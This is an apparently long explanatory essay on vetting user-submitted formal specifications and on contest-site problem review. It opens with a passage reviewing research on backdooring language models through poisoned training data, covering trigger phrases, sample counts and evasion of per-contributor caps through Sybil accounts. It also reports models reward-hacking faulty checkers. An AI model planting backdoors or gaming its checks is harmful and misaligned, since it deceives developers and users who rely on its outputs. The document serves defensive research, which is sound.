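A deliberate attacker would usually want a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain *trigger*. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents it takes to plant one. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

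A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

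One determined author could post 250 challenges, but that may not be enough if the attack relies on weak specifications instead of a trigger phrase. Clean text rarely contains an attacker's trigger phrase, so few clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. A large training set probably contains many correct programs for handling uploads, and these would counteract the poisoned ones. The attack should work best on an unusual topic for which one author supplies nearly all the examples.

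In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product, which Souly and colleagues did not test. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used to train models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. In one version, the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. When it appeared, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of the test prompts, and the smallest did so for 13.1 percent. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a developer who tested only for ability would not have noticed the backdoor.

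*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models whose training data deliberately included harmless poison, which still worked after dilution across trillions of tokens. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), Guo, Shi and colleagues planted a backdoor during reinforcement learning with about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2 percent of the training set, without changing the checker. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) mentions earlier work that poisoned code completion models through contributed training files.

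No one appears to have published an experiment that planted wrong formal specifications in training data and measured what the model learned. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) comes fairly close, but it puts errors into formal proofs, not statements, and uses them to test models that grade proofs. The case for concern therefore rests on Tan's accidental example combined with poisoning experiments on other kinds of text.

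### What a platform and a developer can do with the data

**Provenance records.** A platform can store who wrote each specification, who solved it, and which versions of the specification and libraries the proof used. It can also sign the record so that a developer who gets a copy elsewhere can confirm that nobody altered it. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) extends this to AI agents. A signer that the agent cannot reach signs each action as it happens, and a separate program calculates the reward from the signed record. However, a signature does not make the uploaded specification safer, and an account name does not identify a person. Provenance records are useful mainly because the other measures depend on them.

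**Caps per contributor.** If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, a platform should cap each contributor's records by number. In a set of 100,000 records, a limit of 1 percent per author would allow 1,000, four times what Souly and colleagues needed. Even with a limit of 50, an author could supply 250 by using five accounts, a tactic called a *Sybil attack*. No safe number is known, since 100 documents were found to be too few only for one behaviour in one type of training. Caps do limit the damage from an honest author who repeats the same mistake, but they also exclude good records from the most productive contributors.

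The platform can quarantine new challenges, keeping them out of its training data for a few months while people try to solve them. This should expose many unsatisfiable specifications but fewer weak ones, and an attacker can wait for the quarantine to end. A developer can look for other warning signs during a trial run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using AI judges to examine groups of attempts at the same task. If every attempt failed, the judges assessed whether the task was hard, unclear or broken, and if some passed, they checked whether those attempts had exploited a gap in the tests.

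Before training, the developer can test each specification again and compare the code it accepts with the description. Repairs also need testing. In Rajan's study, 61.9 percent of the tests that an AI wrote to close gaps also rejected the correct fix. An AI judge reported seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was. Closing one gap can also leave others open. One task in the audit of command-line environments allowed independent attacks through fake packages, processes and programs.

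Testing also has to continue during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information a developer normally sees during training is not enough in general to detect wrongly accepted answers. By independently checking some of the answers, they reduced the errors without losing correct answers. How many checks a developer needs depends on the exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at every tenth training step, accuracy that had stopped rising recovered slowly. To prevent a collapse, they had to use the checker at every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger.

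**Removal after a fault is found.** Deleting a record protects only models trained afterwards. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but clean training in Hu and colleagues' experiment left theirs largely intact. Many techniques for finding and removing backdoors rely on statistical traces that are fainter when there are fewer poisoned examples. The surest remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before it trained on the record and repeat the training without that record. This is expensive, and possible only if the developer kept such a copy and logged which records went into each run.

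The developer also has to trace the faulty model's solutions, because they may have become training data for other models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models first learned from another model's solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Removing the cheating examples beforehand prevented this, but the researchers could recognise those examples only because they could measure success without the faulty checker.

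## Automatic tests of a new specification

A faulty specification is much easier to deal with if the platform finds it before publishing the challenge than after a model has trained on it. When an author submits a challenge, the platform can test the specification on known examples in seconds and on random data in minutes. It can also spend hours trying to prove that the specification is faulty.

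For most of these checks, the author must also supply some inputs with correct outputs, some with wrong outputs, and a *reference solution*, which is a program the author believes to be correct.

### Criteria for a good specification

Let P(x) mean that the precondition allows the input x, and S(x, y) that the postcondition accepts y as an output for x. In the sorting challenge P(x) is always true, and the author can give S a definition of its own:

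```lean
def IsSortOf (xs ys : List Int) : Prop :=
  ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs

theorem sortInts_correct (xs : List Int) :
    IsSortOf xs (sortInts xs) := sorry
```

Because the output `ys` is an argument, the platform can test any pair of lists before anyone has written `sortInts`. A good specification then meets five conditions:

1. Some input satisfies the precondition: ∃x P(x).
2. Every allowed input has an acceptable output: ∀x (P(x) → ∃y S(x, y)).
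3. The specification accepts every known correct pair (a, b): P(a) ∧ S(a, b).
4. It rejects every known wrong output b for an allowed input a: P(a) ∧ ¬S(a, b).
5. If the challenge has one right answer per input, the specification accepts only one: ∀x, y, z (P(x) ∧ S(x, y) ∧ S(x, z) → y = z).

Conditions 3 and 4 include P(a) because a specification could otherwise pass by excluding the input. The platform can check that P is false for inputs that the description rules out. A precondition that allows too many inputs can make a challenge impossible, for example by allowing 1 when the task is to find the input's smallest factor other than 1.

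The platform can try to prove conditions 1, 2 and 5 from the formulas alone. The version of the sorting challenge with `≥` meets all three, since it allows every list as input and accepts exactly one output for each, but it requires the wrong order. The platform can detect this error only with an example from outside the specification.

Condition 2 does not guarantee that a solver can win. For example, a challenge might ask for a program that decides whether any given program ever stops. The right answer always exists, but no program can calculate it in every case. A reference solution with a complete proof rules out this problem.

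*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) calls a specification *strong* if it allows at least one input and accepts exactly one output for each allowed input, and *weak* if it accepts several outputs for some input. A machine can check these definitions because they don't refer to the specification's intent, but the results need interpretation. A correct specification for finding any shortest route is weak because two routes can tie, while a specification that mistakenly reverses the intended sort order can still be strong.

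### Examples with known answers

The cheapest check is to insert known pairs into P and S. Six pairs are enough to expose nine faulty versions of the sorting challenge:

| Input | Output | Right verdict | Faulty versions newly exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `[3, 1, 2]` | `[1, 2, 3]` | Accept | `≥` for `≤`; impossible precondition; comparison past the end of the list |
| `[2, 2, 1]` | `[1, 2, 2]` | Accept | `<` for `≤` |
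| `[]` | `[]` | Accept | "And" for "if … then" |
| `[3, 1, 2]` | `[]` | Reject | No permutation theorem; missing parentheses |
| `[2, 2, 1]` | `[1, 2]` | Reject | Same members only |
| `[2, 2, 1]` | `[1, 1, 2]` | Reject | Same members and same length |

These pairs are easy to choose when the faults are already known. An author who thought only of lists like `[3, 1, 2]` would miss four of the nine.

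Each wrong output should also break only one requirement. The output `[2, 1]` for `[3, 1, 2]` is both incomplete and out of order. The version without the permutation theorem still rejects it because of the order, so the test doesn't reveal that the theorem is missing. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, found a case of this among specifications for the Rust verifier Verus. They deleted the precondition that a number N be positive, and no test detected the deletion because every invalid input in the test suite also had an array of the wrong length.

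*FormalizeWithTest*, a small project based on the essay that proposed the Arena, tried such tests on easy contest problems. Claude Sonnet 3.5 translated 30 problems into Lean, and 17 of the specifications compiled. For each known answer, Lean's automatic tactics then tried to prove either that the specification accepted the answer or that it rejected it. Ten specifications accepted every answer, and one rejected a correct answer. For the other six, the tactics left at least one answer undecided.

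Passing all the tests does not justify the high confidence in a specification that the project's page claims, because the tests are pairs of inputs and correct outputs. For example, the sorting challenge's specification would accept all such pairs even without its permutation theorem.

*Verus-SpecGym* shows how much wrong outputs matter when testing a specification. It has 581 problems from Codeforces, each with valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. Most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from "hacks", in which contestants try to break each other's programs. It also extends a Verus feature that turns specifications into ordinary Rust code, so that a specification can be run on tests the verifier could not settle.

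| Model | Passes valid inputs and correct outputs | Passes all tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% |

If the tests had not included invalid inputs and wrong outputs, about a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that passed would have had a known error. The number of tests matters less once there are a few dozen of each kind, because nearly all the specifications that fail the full suite have failed at least one test by then.

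A platform could instead ask an AI model to compare the specification with the description. In the same project, GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 of its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 (26 percent) in which tests had found an error. It also flagged 26 of the 336 that had passed every test, and some of these may contain errors that the tests missed. Another model might do better than one that judges its own work. But unlike a judge's approval, which is only an opinion, a failed test identifies a specific input on which the specification and the expected answer disagree.

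Examples can help even before the specification is finished. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model writes the main definition first and the helper definitions later. In one problem, a bomb clears a row and a column of a grid, and the answer is the position where it should go. The example has a grid with a single cell, at position (1, 1). A faulty helper definition counted positions from 0, so it excluded (1, 1). An automatic solver treated the unwritten definitions as unknowns and found that no way of completing them would make the specification accept the example, so the system could correct the helper immediately.

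### Random inputs and nearby outputs

*Property-based testing* generates many random inputs and checks whether a property holds for each. For condition 2, the platform can run the reference solution on random lists and check that the specification accepts the results. The version with `<` fails this check when a list contains a repeated number. The generator should therefore favour small numbers, because lists of large random integers rarely contain repeats.

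For condition 5, the test looks for a second acceptable output. Random lists are rarely close enough to the right answer to be useful, so LeetProof, the system in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, also makes small changes to the correct output. It flips truth values, shifts numbers slightly, and changes, deletes or inserts list elements. Deleting a 2 from `[1, 2, 2]` gives `[1, 2]`, and lowering the middle number gives `[1, 1, 2]`. These are the two wrong outputs that expose the versions based on membership.

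In LeetProof, an AI model writes the specification along with about ten test cases. After Lean has compiled the specification and an AI judge has reviewed it, random testing checks conditions 3 and 5 on the test cases. In one task, a program must decide whether a list was sorted and then rotated, which moves elements from one end to the other. The draft postcondition required the list to have this property if the result was `true`, but allowed `false` for any list. In random testing, the draft accepted both `true` and `false` for `[1, 2, 3]`. A program that always returned `false` would have passed, as in CLEVER's palindrome problem.

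The researchers ran this process on VERINA's 189 tasks, leaving out one whose data structure prevented an automatic comparison. An AI prover proved 150 of the specifications equivalent to the benchmark's own. Of the other 38, 16 differed because the benchmark's specification was faulty, 14 had a slightly different but valid precondition, and three differed because of ambiguous descriptions. The remaining five were wrong or too strict. Before random testing there were seven such specifications, and the AI judge had approved them all.

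Removing two errors out of seven is a modest gain, and the sample is too small to give a reliable rate. Two of the five remaining specifications imposed a rule that the description didn't contain, such as one for breaking ties. The other three were too restrictive in unusual cases. The test cases happened to satisfy the extra restrictions, so the tests could not reveal them.

Random testing is still worth running because it is quick. It found 13 faulty specifications in VERINA in nine minutes, while comparing specifications with the AI prover took about eight hours. But in CLEVER it flagged far fewer problems than the later audit by Sosso and colleagues, so a platform relying only on random testing could miss most of its errors.

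Statements of the form "there is a number such that …" are harder to test because refuting one means ruling out every candidate. LeetProof looks for a limit on the candidates and tries all those within it. For instance, a position in a list cannot be larger than the list's length.

### Altered programs

*Mutation testing* was originally a way to judge a set of tests. A tool makes a small change to a program, such as replacing `+` with `-`, and checks whether any test fails. If none does, the tests may have a gap. To judge a specification, the tool instead changes the reference solution and checks whether the altered program, called a *mutant*, still meets the specification.

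*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a Dafny program that lists the elements two arrays have in common. Its specification requires every listed element to be in both arrays, but doesn't require every common element to be listed. If the paper's tool deletes the step that adds elements to the list, the program always returns an empty list and Dafny still accepts it.

Their tool makes 40 kinds of changes, some taken from tools for other languages and others from real bug fixes in Dafny projects. They ran it on 794 programs, examined 284 surviving mutants by hand, and found five weak specifications. The yield was low partly because a mutant can survive without changing what the program does, in which case its survival isn't evidence of a weak specification. For example, replacing `x ≤ y` with `x < y` in the insertion sort for `sortInts` only changes which of two equal integers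 comes first, so the output is identical.

A more useful change to the same program makes the helper function return `[]` instead of `[x]` at the end of the list, so the whole program always returns the empty list. The version of the specification without the permutation theorem accepts this mutant. But small changes are unlikely to produce a program that drops only duplicates, so mutation would probably miss the flaw in the version that compares members. Changing the output directly exposes that flaw more easily.

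Silva and colleagues separate harmless mutants from revealing ones by running each survivor alongside the original program. If the two give different outputs for an allowed input, the specification is weak by their definition. The mutant and the input form a certificate that anyone can recheck. In one benchmark problem, a function calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The benchmark had labelled the function's specification strong, but it only requires the result to be at least 0, so a mutant that always returns 0 passes. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0.

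Automatic tests can also certify that a specification is strong. A short piece of code calls the function twice with the same input and asserts that the two results are equal. Dafny reasons about each call using only the function's specification, not its code, so it can prove the assertion only if the specification accepts at most one output for that input.

The team applied both methods to 3,910 verified Dafny functions. The methods settled 91 percent of them automatically, and other certificates that passed the same checks settled the rest. The results contradicted the benchmarks' own labels for 16 percent of the functions, mostly where weak specifications were labelled strong. People had made 19 such mistakes when labelling a group of 218 functions by hand. Human reviewers evidently find it hard to see what a specification fails to rule out.

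Mutation testing takes more work in Lean than in Dafny, because a changed program usually needs a new proof. A platform could first run each mutant on random inputs and discard the mutants whose outputs violate the specification. It would then need an AI prover only for the remaining mutants that behave differently from the original program.

A proof of uniqueness is especially valuable together with a verified reference solution. Suppose the solution is a function f, and its author has proved S(x, f(x)) for every allowed x. If the specification accepts only one output for each allowed x, then S(x, y) holds exactly when y = f(x), and anyone can learn what the specification requires by running the program. With the `≥` version, a user who enters `[3, 1, 2]` gets `[3, 2, 1]` and can see the mistake without reading any Lean. Users can still miss an error that appears only on rare inputs, as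 when testing any program.

### Proofs that a challenge is impossible

Sometimes a platform can disprove the author's claim. For the version with `<`, a prover can use the input `[2, 2]` to show that no function meets both theorems. For the version with an impossible precondition, the prover can show that P(x) is false for every x.

The developers of *Vero* built such proofs into their benchmark in August 2026. It contains 43 software repositories translated into Lean, with 2,705 theorems that an AI agent has to prove about the code. An agent that believes a task is faulty can submit one of three kinds of proof:

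- The reference solution violates at least one of the theorems. This proof does not show whether the theorem or the solution is wrong.
- No program satisfies a particular theorem. The sorting theorem that says "and" where it should say "if … then" is an example.
- A group of theorems is contradictory, although each can be satisfied alone. The two theorems of the `<` version form such a group.

One contradiction concerned Base64, which encodes binary data as text and uses `=` as padding. One theorem required a function to return a special value for `=`, while another required the same function to reject all characters between `9` and `A` in the standard character table, which include `=`. People had reviewed both theorems, and both compiled. GPT-5.5 proved the contradiction in essentially one line, and the developers corrected the second theorem by making an exception for `=`.

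The audits turned up 38 faulty theorems in nine of the repositories. Nearly half of the faults came from a missing condition, such as a requirement that two sequences have the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 and OpenAI's Codex found 30, so either agent alone would have missed some. One of the developers' repairs was also wrong, and the other agent rejected it. The developers then proved the seven repaired theorems in that repository for the reference solution, which is stronger evidence than another failed attempt to refute them.

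These proofs suit an open platform well, because a solver who gets stuck can submit one and the platform can check it without trusting the solver. But they don't help with weak specifications, which are easier to satisfy than they should be. Proofs that a specification requires nothing are also of limited use, because most weak specifications require something, but too little. Wang and colleagues tried to prove, for 7,081 verified AI-written programs, that the precondition was never true or the postcondition was always true, and succeeded for only 104.

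### Attempts to win with a trivial program

The platform can check whether a specification is too weak by having a strong AI prover try to win the challenge with the simplest program it can find. Good candidates are programs that return a constant, an empty list or the input itself. The program that always returns `[]` wins two versions of the sorting challenge, the one without the permutation theorem and the one with missing parentheses. Any program wins the version with the impossible precondition.

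*AlphaVerus* had a language model try to write a program and proof that met a given specification without doing the intended work, for instance by returning an empty array when the specification did not constrain the array's length. Exploits that passed the verifier became examples for the model to learn from in the next round.

This check would expose the fraudulent route challenge, which a prover can win by returning the input unchanged. But a trivial win doesn't always mean that the specification is wrong. For example, the Arena's benchmark problem on filtering a list has a correct one-line solution that calls the library. The platform should therefore review a challenge that has a trivial win rather than reject it automatically.

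A dishonest author can defeat the search by hiding the gap behind a cryptographic hash, because neither random testing nor a strong prover is likely to find the secret text that exploits it. A platform can counter this by requiring the author to prove condition 5, which is impossible if the specification accepts both the right answer and the secret text. For routes, where ties are legitimate, the platform could instead require a proof that all accepted routes visit the required towns and are equally long, using definitions that the platform supplies. The drawback is that honest authors also have to write these proofs or get an AI prover to do it.

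### Two specifications of the same task

The check that takes the most work is to have someone else write a second specification from the description and compare the two. They are equivalent if P₁(x) ↔ P₂(x) for every input and S₁(x, y) ↔ S₂(x, y) for every allowed input and every output. Comparing input-output pairs avoids a flaw in CLEVER's test, which treated any two impossible specifications as equivalent.

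It helps to check separately whether each specification implies the other. Every output that the correct sorting specification accepts also satisfies the version without the permutation theorem, but the weaker version also accepts `[]` for `[3, 1, 2]`. The direction that fails shows which specification is stricter, but not which one is correct.

Wang and colleagues used this method to measure what tests miss. Of the AI-written specifications that passed every available test, 63 percent were proved equivalent to the benchmark's reference. The others may still have been correct, because the verifier may have failed to find a proof, and some may have been better than the reference. To get a clearer measure, the team made 943 small changes to specifications known to be equivalent to their references. The tests caught 82 percent of the changes.

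None of the tests caught any of the 72 changes that made a postcondition stricter. In each case the original program still met the stricter condition, so its outputs showed no problem. Similarly, on a platform, an author's route program might always return the alphabetically first of two tied routes, and the specification might require this by mistake. Every test that uses the program's own outputs would pass, but a solver who breaks ties differently could not win.

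A second specification can reveal such errors and can also show that the official version is too weak. One reference specification in the study described the minimum of an array without requiring it to be an element of the array. Eleven verified AI-written specifications, from five models, all included that requirement. After the team added the requirement, ten of the eleven were equivalent to the reference. The last one differed only because the comparison did not assume that the array was non-empty.

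The benefit of comparing specifications depends on how often two writers make the same mistake. Verus-SpecGym tested GPT-5.3-Codex three times on each of 581 problems. The model wrote a specification that passed every test on all three attempts for 202 problems, and on at least one attempt for 439. On 237 problems, some attempts passed and others failed, so comparing them could have shown that something was wrong. All three attempts failed on the remaining 142, where a comparison would have helped only if they failed in different ways. Some of the failures were files that did not compile, which can be detected without a comparison. A platform should use different models where it can, and shouldn't show them the author's specification.

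The platform can test the description in a similar way. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) had AI agents rebuild software from written descriptions alone. One developer's summary did not say that the program must treat a failed read differently from a failed deletion, and the rebuilt program treated them the same. For a new challenge, several AI models could write programs from the description, and the platform could compare the programs' outputs. If the outputs differ, the description may be ambiguous. If they match but the specification rejects them, the author should recheck the specification.

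### Errors that the tests share with the specification

An author who misunderstands the task will usually write tests with the same misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks sorted lists run from largest to smallest will write `≥` in the specification, supply `[3, 2, 1]` as the correct output for `[3, 1, 2]`, and submit a reference solution that sorts in that direction. This incorrect specification meets all five conditions. At least some of the examples should therefore come from another person, or from an existing site whose answers many programmers have already tested.

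A computer cannot test some specifications by running them. One might accept `true` if a sequence of numbers eventually reaches 1, but a program that follows the sequence will run forever if it never reaches 1. Other specifications take too long to run. Checking directly that a route through 15 towns is the shortest could mean comparing it with more than a trillion other orders, so the platform would have to use smaller examples.

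This restriction seems manageable for contest problems. The Verus-SpecGym team left out problems with unsupported features, such as inputs with decimal fractions. For at least 86 percent of the problems they kept, one of the AI models wrote a specification that the system could run and passed every test. Problems with many correct answers need more work. VeriContest has 61 additional problems that each need their own program to judge outputs, and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that these have no test suites.

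Even a complete set of checks can only compare the specification with other things that people or AI models have written. In the upload challenge, the author might supply `uploads/photo.png` as a correct output for `photo.png`, and `settings` as a wrong one. The specification handles both correctly. Condition 5 doesn't apply, because many safe paths would be acceptable. The search for a trivial program finds one that puts `uploads/` in front of the name, which looks like a reasonable answer. The input `../settings` would expose the fault, but only if whoever writes the tests knows what `..` means in a file path and that visitors must not be able to leave the folder.

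## How competitive programming sites vet problems set by users

Programming contest sites have long published problems by outside authors, and they have routines for finding errors in them before contestants do. The software that marks solutions, called an *online judge*, tests programs as LeetCode does, with hidden inputs and limits on time and memory, and returns a verdict such as "accepted" or "wrong answer".

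The tests take the place of a formal specification. If the tests for a sorting problem contain no repeated numbers, the judge accepts a program that drops duplicates, just as a weak specification would. A single test with a wrong expected output makes the judge reject every correct program, as an unsatisfiable specification would. But contestants can't see the tests. They write a program for the problem as described, so a gap in the tests helps them only if they happen to make a matching mistake.

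### From proposal to contest on Codeforces

Codeforces gets most of its contests, called rounds, from its own users. KAN, one of the site's coordinators, described the procedure in a post for prospective authors. At least one member of a team must have a rating of 2100 or more or have set problems for the site before. The team proposes a complete set of problems, and the site assigns a coordinator, who makes the final decision on each one. KAN's post lists 14 coordinators, and according to a later comment, 22 rounds were in the queue. Authors receive 450 USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, for a round in the lower division (Div. 2) and 1,150 USDT for one that covers both divisions.

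Once the coordinator approves the ideas, the authors build the problems in a system called Polygon. Suppose the task is to put a list of jobs in order so that each job comes after the ones it depends on. The authors write a description, tests and at least one correct solution, along with two helper programs:

- The *validator* checks that each test input obeys the rules in the description. Here it has to reject inputs in which two jobs depend on each other, because they have no valid order.
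- The *checker* judges outputs when a problem has several right answers. If none of n jobs depends on another, all n! orders are right, and comparing outputs with one stored answer would fail nearly every correct program.

The validator serves as a precondition and the checker as a postcondition. Polygon also stores additional solutions, including "wittingly incorrect" ones, according to the system description quoted in *What is Polygon*. The author labels each solution with the verdict it should get. If a solution that ignores some of the dependencies passes, the tests are too weak.

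Authors usually also write a *brute-force* solution, which tries every possibility. It is too slow for the contest but simple enough to trust. In a *stress test*, a script runs it and the main solution on thousands of small random inputs and reports any difference in their outputs. One problem setter, in a discussion on mazihang2022's blog, recommended combining random tests with all the small cases and with inputs designed to catch particular wrong methods.

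Testers then try the whole set. Two days before Round 965, a tester found a blog post that contained the solution to one of the problems, and the coordinator, satyam343, removed it. According to a reply under KAN's post, the coordinator or a tester rewrites half of the problem descriptions in many rounds.

### Hacks

Codeforces also rewards contestants for finding gaps in the tests. Under the preliminary rules Codeforces posted when it introduced the format, a program must first pass between 2 and 10 *pretests*, which typically leave out the largest inputs and the unusual cases. Contestants who pass can lock the problem, after which they can't change their own solution. They can then read the solutions of others in their room of about 20 people and try to *hack* them by submitting an input that makes one fail.

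The judge ignores illegal inputs and uses the jury's solution to determine the correct output. A successful hack earns the hacker 100 points, and the victim loses the points for that problem. A hacker loses 50 points for a failed hack, which discourages guessing. After the contest, the judge reruns the surviving programs on a larger set of tests, which includes tests from hacks, according to qwexd.

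The site later added *uphacking*, which its founder, MikeMirzayanov, announced. For a week after almost any contest, users in the top division can hack any solution. The site automatically adds each successful input to the tests for future submissions, but the official results do not change. According to awoo (2024), contestants in the site's educational rounds get 12 hours after the contest to hack any solution, including their own, and may copy the code to study it.

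Some people have abused the hacking system. In *What if “landmine codes” occur in hackable Codeforces contests?*, Zaoly (2023) described a submission with a deliberate error for one special case, apparently planted so that someone could hack it. MikeMirzayanov's uphacking rules prohibit hacking such programs, and he cited the risk of misuse as the reason for not opening uphacking to everyone.

Hacking also doesn't cover every problem. Around the end of 2025, namespace_std complained that most of the first four problems in Div. 2 rounds no longer allowed hacks during the contest, and that this also disabled uphacks. One of namespace_std's own programs had passed every test even though it stored numbers in a type too small to hold them.

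### When the jury is wrong

The jury's solution supplies the expected output, so a hack cannot override it. According to a reply under the uphacking announcement, the site treats the authors' solutions as correct and reports a system failure if they are not. Someone then has to investigate by hand.

In September 2025, Round 1048 included a problem about sorting a list in which an ordinary move swaps two neighbours and a special move swaps two elements that are two places apart. Contestants had to say whether the special move could reduce the number of moves needed. In the original version, the special move could be used only once. With that limit, it helps exactly when the list contains three elements in decreasing order, not necessarily adjacent. An ordinary move corrects at most one out-of-order pair, but a special move that turns 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3 corrects three.

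maomao90, who helped to prepare the round, removed the limit of one special move to make the description cleaner, thinking that the answer would stay the same. It doesn't, as the list 3, 4, 1, 2 shows. No three of its elements are in decreasing order, but four pairs are in the wrong order, so ordinary moves alone need four steps. Two special moves are enough. Swapping 3 and 1 gives 1, 4, 3, 2, and swapping 4 and 2 finishes the job.

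The jury's solution still looked for three decreasing elements. A stress test should have exposed the error, but the new brute-force solution looked for the same thing. The team's older brute-force solution tried every sequence of moves, but they had written it for the version with the limit. A commenter pointed out that a real brute-force search, even on lists of at most six elements, would have found the error.

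Many contestants guessed the jury's shortcut and passed, but several of the best could not solve the problem because its description did not match the judge. wjy666, one of the authors, announced the mistake two hours into the three-hour contest, and the round did not count towards anyone's rating.

Requiring proofs from contestants could have exposed the error earlier, since nobody can prove the jury's solution correct for the published rules. This would work if the specification defined the moves and required the smallest number of them. But an author could instead write the shortcut into the postcondition and check only whether three elements are in decreasing order. The proof would then be easy, but the specification would contain the same error as the brute-force solution.

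In June 2017, the jury's main solution to a problem in Round 421 was wrong even though the team had apparently taken all the usual precautions, including several testers, a correct brute-force solution and a stress test. KAN (2017), in *Situation with Round 421 problem div. 1A/div. 2C*, reported that the error became visible only when a test from a hack was added to the test set. For one input the jury's answer was 5, but a contestant quoted in *Why the post about CF Round 421 was closed after found bug* had an example that achieved 4. When KAN wrote the post, nobody had a solution they could prove correct. That round was unrated too.

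The site can sometimes make a narrower correction. In Round 1004 (February 2025), the fault was in an *interactor*, a program that exchanges messages with the contestant's program. No correct solution had failed because of it. According to sevlll777's announcement, the round became unrated only for contestants who had lost rating and whose solution worked with the faulty interactor but not with the repaired one. In Round 891, the tests for one problem included queries with x = 0, which the description ruled out. According to a reply to I_am_Polish_Girl, the organisers removed those tests, cancelled the hacks that relied on them and judged all submissions again.

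### The Kattis and ICPC problem package

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and Kattis, an online judge, share a file format for problems. A *problem package* is a folder that contains the description, the tests, the validators and example programs. The example programs are in subfolders named after the verdict they should get, such as `accepted`, `wrong_answer` and `time_limit_exceeded`. The `verifyproblem` tool runs them all and reports any that get a different verdict. Newer versions of the format also support invalid inputs and wrong outputs, which the validators must reject.

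Polygon stores much the same material. A package is easy to move, so another site can repeat the checks without trusting the first one. But the checks can't reveal a mistake that the author made consistently in every file. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that even the ICPC World Finals had an incorrect test, in Problem J in 2007.

### Codewars

On Codewars, users write the problems, called *kata*, and other users decide which ones to approve. In spring 2020, according to the discussion *Invitation to join the Codewars Lean community, Round 2* (Leung, 2020), users needed 300 points of "honor" to propose a kata, which they earned mainly by solving other people's. The author also had to supply a working solution, so no one could propose the Collatz conjecture without first proving it.

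A new kata starts in a beta stage. Users who have completed it and have at least 25 honor can vote on how satisfied they were and rate its difficulty. An author with fewer than ten approved kata needs 12 votes and 80 percent satisfaction to get an easy kata approved, but only 5 votes and 70 percent for one at the hardest levels. Enough bad votes can retire a kata during beta.

On Codewars, only people who have solved a problem, or kata, can vote on it. An impossible kata therefore never leaves beta, but one with a weak specification can still be approved. Leung found that voters were more generous to proof problems than to ordinary programming problems, because proof problems were scarce and people wanted more. One Lean kata was approved the day after it was published. By late April 2020, the site had 51 Lean kata, many still in beta, and about 75 Coq kata. Support for Coq as a language had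 itself just left beta after almost a year.

Leung thought that a proof kata took about as much effort to write as to solve. An ordinary kata takes considerably more effort to write than to solve, because the author has to design fixed tests, random tests and tests for unusual cases. Proof katas are easier to write because their authors skip this work, but the work would also have tested the statement. Because of a long-standing bug, the server also didn't check that the author's solution passed when a kata was first published, so the site could publish a problem that nobody could solve.

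The disputes over Lean kata were mostly about definitions. For a series on limits, Leung defined "from some point on" using a real number N, where mathematicians normally use a natural number. Both versions describe the same limits. But Patrick Massot, who had written dozens of such exercises for students, objected that a real N forces solvers to keep converting between kinds of number, and Leung changed the definition. Massot also wondered whether solvers should prove the results from scratch or use the much more general theorems in Mathlib. Leung said either was fine and the site could not block parts of the library for a single kata.

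The site's software also limited what authors could require. Jalex Stark wanted a kata that required a proof of a logical statement without the law of excluded middle. Codewars permitted the same axioms in every Lean kata, so an author could ask for such a proof in the description, but the checker could not enforce it. The Coq setup let authors choose the axioms for each kata. Codewars' *Lean* page says that authors "usually" display the definitions that a kata loads in advance, which should be compulsory on a platform with untrusted authors.

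### Two sites for proof contests

Proving for Fun, a prototype that Maximilian Haslbeck and Simon Wimmer built in Munich, splits each problem into an informal story and three Isabelle files. `Defs` contains the definitions, `Submission` is a template for the solver's work, and `Check` restates the theorem and proves it by citing the solver's version. The solver uploads only `Submission`, and Isabelle must finish checking it within 10 seconds. All three files are public, so solvers can test a proof locally before submitting it.

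Anyone who wants to host a contest on the site has to email the developers. Strangers cannot post problems directly. The site held monthly contests in 2018 and 2019 and a competition called Proof Ground each year from 2019 to 2021. The later contests on its list are all for university courses, where the problem setter also teaches the class and can correct a bad statement in the next lecture.

In October 2025, paxaq (2025), in *[Project Announcement] Proof-based Competitive Math Online Judge*, proposed a site where people would compete at olympiad mathematics by submitting proofs in Lean. The site would start with Mathlib, and the community could build a library for contest mathematics if enough people were interested. The developer asked Lean users for advice in *Competitive Math Online Judge* (Azhdarov, 2025) and put a proof of concept online that November.

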